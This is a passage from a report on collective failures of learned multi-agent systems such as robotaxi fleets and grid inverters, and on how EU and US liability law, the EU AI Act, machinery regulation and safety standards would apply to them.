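| Odessa, 2021 | Common cause: similar protective settings | An inverter that shuts down after a brief disturbance | Plants 200 miles apart reducing output together |
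| San Francisco, December 2025 | Common cause (dark signals), then many cars stopping at once | A car that waits for confirmation | The backlog of requests and the jammed hotline |
| Wuhan, 2026 | Common cause (reportedly a lost connection), then many cars stopping at once | A car that stops in its lane when it loses contact | Blocked main roads and too little help for passengers |

Odessa is the clearest case of a failure that engineers could have found in advance. NERC and Texas RE conclude that detailed simulations of each plant should have revealed all the problems before the plant joined the grid. Conventional grid studies cannot reveal them because they leave out too much of the inverters' fast controls.

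A test of one car in San Francisco might have counted as a success, because the car would have stopped at the dark signal, requested confirmation from staff, received it within seconds and driven on. The failure appeared only when many cars needed the same staff at once. A test of one Apollo Go car could have revealed the stop in a traffic lane, but an engineer might have accepted it as a rare inconvenience.

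Operators can test for group failures without putting the public at risk. They could cut the cloud connection to an entire simulated fleet, or send the real support staff a thousand simulated requests in an hour. A comparable test for a learned team would give every agent the same fault at the same time and include the people and communication links the team depends on.

### What case reports leave out

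Companies control much of the evidence. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a regulator's conference in January 2026, Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles, but did not disclose how many cars had stalled. San Francisco's filing uses stoppage data from Waymo, but the city says its own records cannot provide a comprehensive view. In Texas, the grid operator's reports did not name the affected plants, but investigators obtained data from the owners, which is why the Odessa findings are far more detailed than those for Erith or Wuhan.

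Case reports also give no failure rate unless someone records how long the systems ran without trouble. Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings counts only successes, so nobody can calculate how often a crossing failed without knowing how many cars got stuck. Distance driven can be misleading too. Apollo Go had covered more than 240 million kilometres without a driver by mid-2026, but a citywide stoppage is a failure of the whole fleet, so the relevant exposure is the time each city's fleet has been in service, which is only a few years per city. Three stoppages in San Francisco within 11 months do not establish a rate either, because a period chosen to begin and end with an incident makes incidents look more frequent than they are.

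Some failures look easier to foresee in hindsight than they were. Waymo says its confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages, and before December its engineers had many other possible emergencies to plan for. The owners at Odessa have less of an excuse, because they had years of published warnings.

Human-run systems also fail together. During the San Francisco power cut, human drivers encountered the same dark signals and formed their own jams. Police directed traffic by hand, and the city advised residents to stay at home. None of these accounts measures how much worse the driverless cars made the congestion. The Next Web (2026) points out that a driver who falls ill creates one hazard, while a fleet-wide failure can create hundreds at once. Jams of human drivers are also easier to clear, because a police officer can wave a driver through a dark intersection, whereas responders facing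 a stalled robotaxi had to wait for Waymo to answer the phone or move the car themselves.

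## Who would pay for harm under current liability law

When a team of robots injures someone, the law often allows the victim to be compensated without proof of which robot or company caused the accident. Dividing the cost among the businesses involved is harder, especially if the robots learned their behaviour together.

Suppose a warehouse uses robot A from company X and robot B from company Y. An integrator trained a joint policy for both robots and installed it. The warehouse operator later retrained the policy with a smaller penalty for close passes, so that the robots would spend less time waiting. Robot A then swings out of a narrow aisle to make room for B and breaks the leg of one of the operator's employees. The brakes and sensors of both robots worked. Treatment and lost income come to €300,000.

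No court is known to have ruled on harm caused by behaviour that several machines learned together, so lawyers have to reason from general rules.

### Who counts as a manufacturer in Europe

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, manufacturers have to pay for damage from defective products even if they took every care. *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024) replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) changed that date from 9 December. Older robots stay under the 1985 rules, but a product that someone substantially modifies and puts back into use counts as new.

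The integrator is a manufacturer because it developed the policy. Whether X and Y are liable for defects in the policy depends on whether they authorised it or consented to its installation. If X approved it for robot A, X is liable for a defect that the policy introduced, even though the hardware is sound. If Y only sold robot B with an open interface, Y would be liable only for defects in the robot as supplied, because making it technically possible to add software does not count as consent.

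The operator becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. Reducing the penalty for close passes could well meet both conditions.

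The definition of a manufacturer includes a business that develops a product for its own use, so an operator can qualify even if it has sold nothing. Ordinary use does not make a business a manufacturer. For example, Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, takes the view that a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT does not become one.

| Business | Why it might be liable | Its most promising defence |
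|---|---|---|
| Integrator | It developed the policy | The operator's retraining caused the defect, and the integrator had no control over it |
| X | It approved a policy that made its robot defective | Neither the robot nor the approved policy was defective |
| Y | Robot B itself was defective | Someone else added the policy without Y's consent |
| Operator | It substantially modified the policy | The defect is in a part that the retraining did not affect |

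The integrator loses its defence if it authorised the retraining, because the change then counts as within its control. Merely keeping the ability to send updates also counts as control. A company that sells retraining tools may therefore remain liable for what its customers do with them.

### When a learned team is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public can rightly expect. Courts must consider any ability the product has to learn after sale, and the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The integrator therefore cannot avoid liability by arguing that nobody programmed A to swing out of the aisle.

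The rule on other products helps when robots are each safe alone but dangerous together. If X could foresee that robot A would share aisles with B, X cannot defend A just by showing that it drives safely in an empty building. But X may not have been able to foresee that A's conventions would clash with those of a model released three years later.

Warnings do not make a defective product safe, so a line in the manual about unpredictable movements would not protect the integrator. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, which could matter for the supplier of a safety guard. If one product in a series has proved defective, a court may treat others in the series as defective without examining each one. A finding against robots in one warehouse might therefore help workers in others if the robots share a network. No court has yet decided whether copies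 of a trained policy form such a series.

### What the worker has to prove

The worker has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. If the claim is plausible, the court must order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets and require the defendants to present evidence in an understandable form. The worker could ask for the robots' logs, the policy versions before and after retraining, the change to the reward and any test results. These rules apply only to evidence held by defendants, and national law governs disclosure by outsiders, so the worker has a reason to sue every business that might hold useful evidence.

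A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these cases:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this type of harm. The rule may be a requirement to keep logs.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in normal or foreseeable use.

Another presumption applies when proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure. The worker then has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely, and does not have to explain how the system works. The European Parliament and Council of the EU cite machine learning as an example of the complexity that can make proof this difficult. If logged near misses doubled after the retraining, a court might presume that the policy was defective, and the worker would not need to use any method for tracing the failure to one robot. The defendants could still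 rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the old policy would have made the same move.

The worker benefits from the fact that one integrator trained the whole team, because the joint policy is then a single product with a known manufacturer. If X and Y had trained their robots separately, the evidence might show only that one of the two robots was defective, but not which one. The directive has no specific rule for that situation. Under German civil law, people who take part in the same dangerous conduct are all responsible if nobody can establish whose act caused the harm. It is unsettled whether courts would extend that rule to robots from two manufacturers.

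### Defences and shared liability

Manufacturers normally escape liability if the defect probably arose after sale. They cannot use this defence for defects caused by software, updates or a lack of safety updates within their control. The integrator might also blame X's instructions. If X had wrongly stated that A brakes at 1 m/s² on any floor, the maker of the policy could argue that the defect came from that statement.

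The development risk defence is more important for learned systems. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect was undiscoverable given the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, but proving that it did not know of the defect itself is not enough. Published experiments have shown for years that learned teams can fail in unfamiliar combinations, so the integrator would struggle to argue that this type of problem was unknown. But it could argue that no feasible amount of testing would have revealed this particular move. Courts would then have to decide whether a defect that would take thousands of years of testing to find is "discoverable".

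If several businesses are liable, the worker can claim the full €300,000 from any of them. If the integrator and X are both liable and the worker collects from X, X can seek a contribution from the integrator under national law. If the integrator is bankrupt, X bears the whole cost. The businesses can agree in advance how to split the cost, but no contract can reduce what they owe the worker. A manufacturer that integrates a small company's software can also agree not to seek a contribution from that company. The worker's own carelessness can reduce the award, but the act of an outsider, such as a hacker, does not.

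The operator's position is less clear because it is also the employer. In Germany, statutory accident insurance pays injured employees, who generally cannot sue their employer unless it caused the harm intentionally. The directive leaves such insurance schemes in place but forbids national laws that exclude a manufacturer's liability. It does not specify what happens when an employer has become a manufacturer by retraining its robots. An insurer that has paid the worker can take over the worker's claim against the other businesses if national law or a contract allows it.

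### Losses outside the directive

The directive protects people rather than businesses, so the same collision could cause losses that it does not cover.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| The worker's treatment and lost income | Yes |
| The worker's pain and suffering | If national law allows it |
| The worker's phone, used at work and at home | Yes |
| Damaged robots and stock | No, they are used only for business |
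| Corrupted order records | No, they are business data |
| Sales lost while the warehouse is closed | No, this is purely financial loss |

If a fire spread from the warehouse to a neighbour's home, the neighbour would have a claim under the directive, but the owner of stock in the shop next door would not. Businesses have to rely on their contracts and insurance, or prove that someone was at fault.

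Injuries during testing may also fall outside the directive, because a manufacturer is not liable if it has not placed the product on the market or put it into service. A laboratory trial would probably be exempt, but one that handles real customers' orders looks more like a first commercial use.

### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were late. Less than four months before the deadline, the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law later, on 8 October. Austria had only a ministry's draft five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky. Northern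 Ireland also has to apply the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

In a country that has not yet passed a law implementing the directive, the worker cannot enforce it directly against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the worker might be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

National versions also differ. Finland excludes the development risk defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. The Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier for claimants to use the presumptions. Reed Smith points out that the directive does not expressly allow countries to vary this threshold, so courts may have to decide whether they can.

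The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, allowed courts to presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. These provisions could have helped with claims against an operator that had used the robots carelessly without modifying them.

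*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament's centrist parties split in October 2026 over whether to revive AI liability legislation. Socialist and Green members wanted a new law, and one of them asked for it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. That act sets duties for companies but does not itself give an injured person a claim for compensation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and the Socialist member Brando Benifei discuss the remaining gaps, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along a supply chain.

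### The same accident in the United States

In the United States, workers' compensation would normally pay first. It covers medical treatment and part of the worker's lost wages without proof of fault, but not pain and suffering. In exchange, the worker usually cannot sue the employer. The operator may therefore have the strongest protection from a lawsuit of any business involved, even though it made the last change to the policy.

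The worker can still sue X, Y and the integrator. A negligence claim requires the worker to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. An integrator that never tested the two models together near people would be vulnerable to such a claim.

Design defect claims focus on the product instead. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) describes two tests that Florida courts use. Under the first, a product is defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and omitting that design made the product unreasonably unsafe.

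The worker could propose a guard that slows every robot to walking pace within three metres of a person. The worker would not have to explain the joint policy, only show that the guard was feasible and would have prevented the injury. The defendants could answer that sudden braking might cause other collisions. Under Florida law, the court would judge the design by the knowledge available when the product was made.

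US law also protects component suppliers that had little to do with the finished product. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, a supplier is liable if its component was defective, or if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design and the integration made the product defective. Y would probably not be liable if it only sold a sound robot, but X might be if its engineers helped design the reward for the joint policy.

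Sometimes a victim can show that several parties were careless but not which of them caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired shotguns toward a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that his shot was not the cause, and held both liable because neither could.

This rule, called alternative liability, would help the worker if X and Y had each negligently supplied a robot with a faulty sensor and only one of the faults had caused the collision. It would not help if only one company had been careless, because the rule applies only when all the defendants were at fault. It also fits jointly learned behaviour poorly. In the hunting case only one shot did the harm, whereas in the aisle both robots contributed, because A swung out when it did because B was coming. Courts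 can hold several careless parties liable for a single injury they caused together, but the worker still has to show what each company did wrong.

States differ on whether one defendant can be made to pay another's share. Suppose the worker's loss is $300,000, and a jury assigns 50% of the fault to the operator, 30% to the integrator and 20% to X. If each defendant pays only its own share, as is generally the case in Florida, the worker receives a total of $150,000 from the integrator and X. The worker can't recover the operator's half in the lawsuit because the operator, as the employer, is immune, although workers' compensation makes up part of it. In a state with full joint liability, the worker might collect all $300,000 from the integrator.

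### How a jury divided fault in Benavides v. Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how an American jury can divide fault between a person and the maker of an automated system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at more than 60 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* notes that Autopilot had detected the stop sign and the parked car.

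In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation is about $43 million. The plaintiffs had argued that the car should have restricted where drivers could use Autopilot, monitored the driver with a camera and braked for hazards outside its lane.

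The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports Tesla in the appeal, argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash and that McGee had overridden the safety features by pressing the accelerator. It also warns that such verdicts discourage companies from offering new safety technology. The Washington Legal Foundation, which also supports Tesla, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible.

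Electrek reports that Judge Beth Bloom upheld the judgment on 20 February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The appeal was pending as of July 2026, according to the latest entry on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), so the amounts and the division of fault could still change.

The jury could arrive at 33% by weighing what McGee had done against the safeguards Tesla had left out, without a formal measure of causal share. A jury in the warehouse case could compare the integrator's testing with the operator's retraining in the same way. But *Benavides* involved one car, one manufacturer and a human driver, so it offers little guidance on dividing fault between two robots that responded to each other.

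### Vehicle schemes that pay the victim first

Road traffic law in Britain and Germany largely separates compensating the victim from deciding who was to blame. This separation would apply if two automated vans with a joint control policy injured a pedestrian.

| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays first | The vehicle's insurer | The registered keeper's insurer |
| What the victim has to show | The vehicle was driving itself and at least partly caused the accident | The injury happened through the operation of the vehicle |
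| Limit on compensation for injuries | None | €10 million in total for accidents caused by automated driving |
| Who may pay in the end | Anyone legally responsible, such as the manufacturer | The manufacturer or another vehicle's keeper |

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer still has to pay an injured pedestrian if the vehicle's owner fails to install a safety-critical update, but it may recover money from the owner. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper avoids liability only in narrow circumstances, such as an extraordinary outside event.

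With two vans, the pedestrian could claim from either insurer without showing which van made the wrong move. The insurers would then have to work out their shares. They can afford experts to examine the vans' learned policy, but they may decide that an investigation would cost more than it is worth and split the bill.

Neither scheme would normally cover the warehouse collision. Britain's applies to approved self-driving vehicles on roads and in other public places. Germany's exempts most vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometres per hour, and a robot with a top speed of 2 metres per second reaches only about 7 kilometres per hour. Accident insurance gives warehouse staff similar cover, but a visiting contractor might have to rely on product liability.

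### Limits on what electricity companies owe

Many blackout victims would receive little or no compensation, whether or not a team of learned agents caused the blackout. In the United States, state-approved terms of service often exempt utilities from paying for interruptions unless the utility was grossly negligent or acted deliberately.

A utility may not have to pay for harm caused by a blackout even if it was grossly negligent. During the 1977 blackout in New York, Julius Strauss fell on an unlit staircase in his apartment building and sued the utility, Consolidated Edison. Another case had already established that the company was grossly negligent, but New York's highest court rejected Strauss's claim in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985) because the landlord, not Strauss, had the contract for electricity in the shared areas. The judges were concerned that the company would otherwise owe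 money to an almost unlimited number of people. The Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the grid operator ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which protects it from most lawsuits for damages.

German rules limit a local network operator's liability to €5,000 per customer for property damage caused by ordinary negligence. Customers can sometimes avoid this limit by claiming under product liability law, because electricity counts as a product. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that a network operator was liable under product law for a voltage surge that damaged household appliances. The new directive keeps electricity on the list of products and drops the old €500 deduction for property damage. If learned controllers let the voltage rise too far, a household could therefore claim for a ruined refrigerator. Claiming for a blackout under these rules is harder, because the company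 has delivered no electricity that could be defective.

### Whether the law leaves a gap

For the injured worker, learning machines mostly do not create the "liability gap" that critics of current law often describe, in which nobody is liable because nobody chose or could have predicted the harmful action. Accident insurance pays regardless of who chose the action, and the directive does not require fault or a prediction of the exact behaviour. Several businesses may be liable for the full amount.

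The law has gaps elsewhere. Product liability requires a defect, and a team of robots can injure someone without being defective. Suppose the robots hurt one person in ten million hours, far fewer than human-driven forklifts do. A court might find them as safe as the public can expect, and an injured visitor would then receive nothing under the product liability directive. Businesses with damaged stock may have to prove fault without the help that the withdrawn directive might have provided. In parts of the United States, an immune employer's share of fault can reduce what an injured worker receives.

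Most of these gaps also exist for conventional machines. Learning mainly makes it harder to prove what went wrong and to divide the cost. X may pay €300,000 and then spend years disputing whether the integrator's training or the operator's change was to blame. A company that cannot estimate its share may charge more or refuse to let its robots join a mixed team. This uncertainty can discourage deployment even where victims are well protected.

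### Treating the fleet as one unit, or pooling the cost

In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission proposed treating some combinations of products as a "commercial and technological unit". If a victim could show that some part of the unit had caused the harm in a way that triggers liability, but not which part, all the businesses that provided its parts would be jointly liable. To decide whether products formed such a unit, courts would consider whether the businesses marketed them together, how much the products depended on each other and whether they worked only in that combination. Robots that run one joint policy would be strong candidates for this treatment. In 2014 the American law professor David Vladeck made a related proposal for driverless cars, under which companies engaged in a common enterprise would share liability without a finding of individual fault.

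Such a rule would help most when X and Y trained their robots separately, since the worker would not have to identify the defective one. However, Y might have to pay for an accident that its robot did nothing to cause. Small suppliers might avoid mixed fleets for that reason, leaving the market to large companies that sell complete systems. Courts would also have to decide which companies are part of the unit, for instance whether it includes the one that supplied the floor map.

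The businesses could also pay into a common insurance pool that compensates victims regardless of who was at fault. Congress introduced a version of this for the American nuclear industry in 1975. Each reactor's operator carries its own insurance, and if the damage from an accident exceeds that cover, all the operators contribute to a shared second layer.

Pooling losses can weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose four businesses share all losses equally, and one of them could prevent €100,000 of expected harm by spending €40,000 on better brakes. The brakes are worthwhile overall, but that business would save only €25,000 itself, so it has a reason not to buy them. The pool could charge careless members more, but it would then have to work out who was careless, which is the problem it was meant to avoid.

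Common-cause failures create a further difficulty for insurers. If 500 warehouses each have an independent 1% chance of a serious accident in a year, an insurer can expect about five claims. If they all run the same control policy and a shared defect is the only danger, there may be no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 500 claims in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital to cover the bad year.

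Contracts can settle some of this before an accident. *When Engineering Meets Economics* (Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser) compares two ways of controlling automated vehicles and applies them to contracts between the businesses that build the vehicles. A contract can be based on behaviour, such as whether the integrator ran the agreed tests, or on outcomes, such as the number of collisions. Outcomes are easier to measure, but in a mixed team they depend on everyone's work. The warehouse contract could make the integrator responsible for the policy it delivered and the operator responsible for any version it retrained without approval. The parties would then need only a record of which version was running, although they could still disagree about whether the old version would also have hit the worker.

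## What approval rules and ethics codes require before deployment

Approval rules determine what a company has to show before its learned controllers go into use. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets detailed duties, mainly for AI systems it classes as high-risk. It doesn't distinguish between one learned controller and a team of them, so what each duty requires depends on whether "the system" means a single robot or all the robots together.

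### Which learned teams are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of its use. The list adopted by the European Union (2024) includes systems intended as safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A system can also be high-risk because of a product. According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, the system must be either the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product must be covered by certain EU laws and need an assessment by an outside body.

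A safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or whose failure would endanger people or property. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July 2026, excludes systems that serve only non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation or convenience. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts, whatever its purpose. A joint policy trained only to speed up deliveries can therefore be a safety component if a malfunction could send a robot into a person. If a certified laser scanner outside the policy always stops the robot in time, the manufacturer can argue that a failure of the policy endangers nobody, which may exempt the policy from the strictest rules.

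The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give practical examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, according to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

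The table applies the examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* to learned teams.

| Learned team | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Traffic signals that adjust to live traffic | High-risk |
| Signs that post speed limits automatically | Not listed, but probably high-risk because they influence traffic directly, as signals do |
| Controllers that switch power lines | Not listed, but probably high-risk if an error could endanger people |
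| Traffic analysis or demand forecasts that trigger nothing directly | Not high-risk |

The examples are hard to apply to decision aids in control rooms. The Commission counts a system that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if its purpose is to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdowns, but not if its purpose is to let an operator check the anomalies. A tool like GridOptions could fit either description.

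Vehicles and, since the 2026 amendment, machinery come under their own sector laws. An AI system in one of these products can still be high-risk, but most of the act's duties do not apply to it directly. For fully automated vehicles, EU approval rules from 2022 suggest a target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers can use another measure if they justify it. By the rule of three, showing from road data alone that vehicles meet this target would take 30 million hours of operation without a death. The target also does not cover fleet failures that kill no one, such as a hundred cars blocking a ring road.

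### The dates now in force

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so no record exists yet of how assessors will treat a joint policy.

The delay is partly due to late technical standards. A system that conforms to the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to meet the legal duties those standards cover. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), only one such standard for high-risk AI had appeared by October 2026, and it covers quality management. Developers have no harmonised standard for robustness.

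Systems on the market before these dates, and later units of the same model, are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that puts a team of learned grid controllers into service in November 2027 could therefore keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties. Retraining the policy to fix a weakness might count as a significant change and bring in all of those duties, which gives the company a reason to leave the weakness alone. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include many traffic signals, have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

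### One system or several

If one company trains and sells a whole team, the natural reading is that the team is one AI system. Signs like those on Interstate 24, which share a policy and a software platform, would then go through assessment together. If two companies each sell a robot model with its own policy, each model is more likely to be a separate system, and each company could assess its robots without the other's present. An integrator that trains a joint policy for both robot models and markets the result would normally be responsible for assessing the combination.

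The European Commission's draft guidelines cover complex or interconnected AI systems (Arthur Cox, *EU AI Act*, 2026), but they deal with classification, not how to test a team of agents.

The 2026 amendment helps integrators that turn someone else's AI system into a high-risk one by requiring the original provider to share known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Suppliers of parts for a high-risk system must also agree in writing on the information and technical access they will give.

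### What the duties mean for a joint policy

The European Union's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications. In a team of signs, an investigator looking for the one that failed first needs each sign's observations as well as the limits it posted. The article requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", but it does not specify whether each agent needs its own record, and it does not mention synchronised clocks.

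**Information for users.** The provider's instructions must cover the system's tested accuracy and robustness, and foreseeable circumstances that could create a risk. Robots break down, so a missing teammate is a foreseeable circumstance. An operator cannot tell from results for ten working robots how nine will perform. The provider should therefore report tests of incomplete teams, although the act does not explicitly require this.

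The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must understand its relevant capacities and limitations, as *EU AI Act human oversight* explains, and be able to override it or stop it in a safe state. *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) also requires the business using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In a team of robots, a separate stop button for each could meet this duty for every individual robot and still leave one stuck behind another that has been stopped. The evidence on whether explanations give operators enough understanding so far comes mostly from small studies with students.

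**Robustness.** The act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults inside the system or its environment, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. This covers a failing teammate whether the "system" is the whole team, in which case the failure is an internal fault, or a single robot, in which case the teammate is one of the "other systems" it interacts with. The act sets no failure rate and no list of faults to test. It suggests redundancy as one solution, but redundancy does little against common-cause failures.

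If a system keeps learning in use, its provider must reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape the system's later inputs. In a team, a loop can run through several agents. If agent A starts to wait more often in an aisle, agent B learns to drive in more often, and A's experience then favours waiting even more. Checking A's learning without B would miss this. The rule does not apply to frozen policies, although they can also influence their own inputs. For example, a frozen policy that controls a road sign can slow traffic, and the slower traffic then becomes part of its input.

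A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the act's requirements or alters the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning, its provider can define permitted changes in advance, but separate limits for each agent may not be enough. Suppose agents A and B each drive into the aisle 20% of the time, independently, and the provider allows each probability to change by up to 10 percentage points. If both rise to 30%, the chance that both drive in at once rises from 4% to 9%.

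Mixed fleets cause a similar difficulty. Ten interchangeable robots, each running one of three versions of a policy, can form 66 teams, 63 of which mix versions. If each version is approved as a separate system, the act does not clearly require anyone to assess the mixed teams. For critical infrastructure, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so an outside body would not necessarily notice the omission.

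### No individual right to an explanation

Article 86 of the act gives people a right to an explanation when a business or authority uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. But the current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 86*, makes an exception for critical infrastructure. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 15* confirms that the exception covers safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

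A driver delayed by learned traffic signals, or a household cut off by a learned grid controller, therefore cannot use Article 86 to ask why. Warehouse workers and passengers in driverless cars generally cannot either, because the right does not cover systems that are high-risk only as part of a regulated product. Anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the act can complain to the supervising authority, which can investigate. The operator's staff still receive the provider's instructions. But the act does not directly entitle an injured person to an explanation of what the team of agents did.

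### Machinery with self-evolving behaviour

Warehouse robots are machinery, so they fall under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces the European Union's older machinery directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning, and similar systems built into a machine. A learned person detector that triggers an emergency stop could be such a component, but a learned route planner on a robot with a conventional emergency stop probably would not be.

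The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A policy that keeps learning clearly fits, but a manufacturer might argue that a frozen policy does not, since its behaviour no longer evolves. A regulator could reply that the behaviour evolved in training and that the resulting network is just as hard to inspect.

Machines with self-evolving control systems must stay within their defined task and space of movement, and people must be able to correct them at any time. The manufacturer must also make it possible to record data about safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year. A fixed boundary for each robot is easy to check, but like the reservation system described earlier, it does not stop robots from blocking each other.

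The regulation can also treat several machines as one if their makers arrange and control them to work as an integral whole towards the same end. This rule was written with production lines in mind, but robots running one joint policy could plausibly count as one machine. The integrator would then have to assess the risks of the whole team.

Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the 2026 amendment exempts machinery from the AI Act's technical obligations. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028, including those on logging, oversight and robustness. It does not have to carry over the AI Act's duty to assign competent overseers or its rule on fresh assessment. The Machinery Regulation's own rule on substantial modifications applies to unplanned changes that create a hazard or increase a risk and that require new protective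 measures. A retrained policy that makes jams more frequent may not meet that test.

### What technical standards ask for

Engineers also work to technical standards, which are usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

| Standard | Applies to | Evidence | Treatment of fleets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements for AI components, suitable training data, tests, a reasoned safety argument and monitoring after release | Concerned with hazards from one vehicle |
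| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, especially driverless vehicles | A safety case: an argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe | Can include fleet hazards, but prescribes no test of a team |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks and their systems | Tests of braking, speed control and detection of people, plus reliability levels for safety functions | Covers the site and control system, but not the quality of joint decisions |

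ISO 3691-4 sets the most specific targets. It generally calls for the safety function that detects people to fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. Scanner manufacturers can support such a figure with known component failure rates and duplicate circuits. A neural network has no comparable component data, so its developer would rely much more on testing. Manufacturers therefore have a practical reason to leave the emergency stop to conventional hardware and use learning to plan routes.

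UL 4600 is better suited to new kinds of hazard because it does not prescribe a fixed set of tests. A developer could claim that the team stays safe when any one member fails, support the claim with simulations and site trials, and record whether it holds in use. An assessor could then challenge the claim by asking, for example, about two simultaneous failures or a lost connection to the whole fleet. This process still depends on someone thinking of the right hazard, and a safety case that did not consider remote staff receiving a thousand requests at once would not have covered what happened in San Francisco.

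The R15.08 series of American standards for industrial mobile robots includes a part on installing robots or fleets at a particular site. That part requires the integrator to consider the robots and the site together, but it gives no method for checking a learned joint policy.

### Ethics codes for automated driving

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German government published 20 rules for automated and connected driving. One rule permits self-learning systems in vehicles only if they make driving safer and meet the safety requirements for controlling the vehicle. The commission also recommended that a neutral body keep a catalogue of test scenarios. For teams of agents with learned policies, the catalogue could include scenarios in which a teammate stalls, agents run different versions of a policy, or the connection to an entire fleet is lost.

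In another rule, the commission considered central control of all vehicles through a digital network ethically questionable if total surveillance of road users and manipulation of the vehicles could not be ruled out. A company that can send one new policy to every car has a form of central control, even if cooperative MARL lets each car act on its own observations. An attacker who took over the update system would have the same control.

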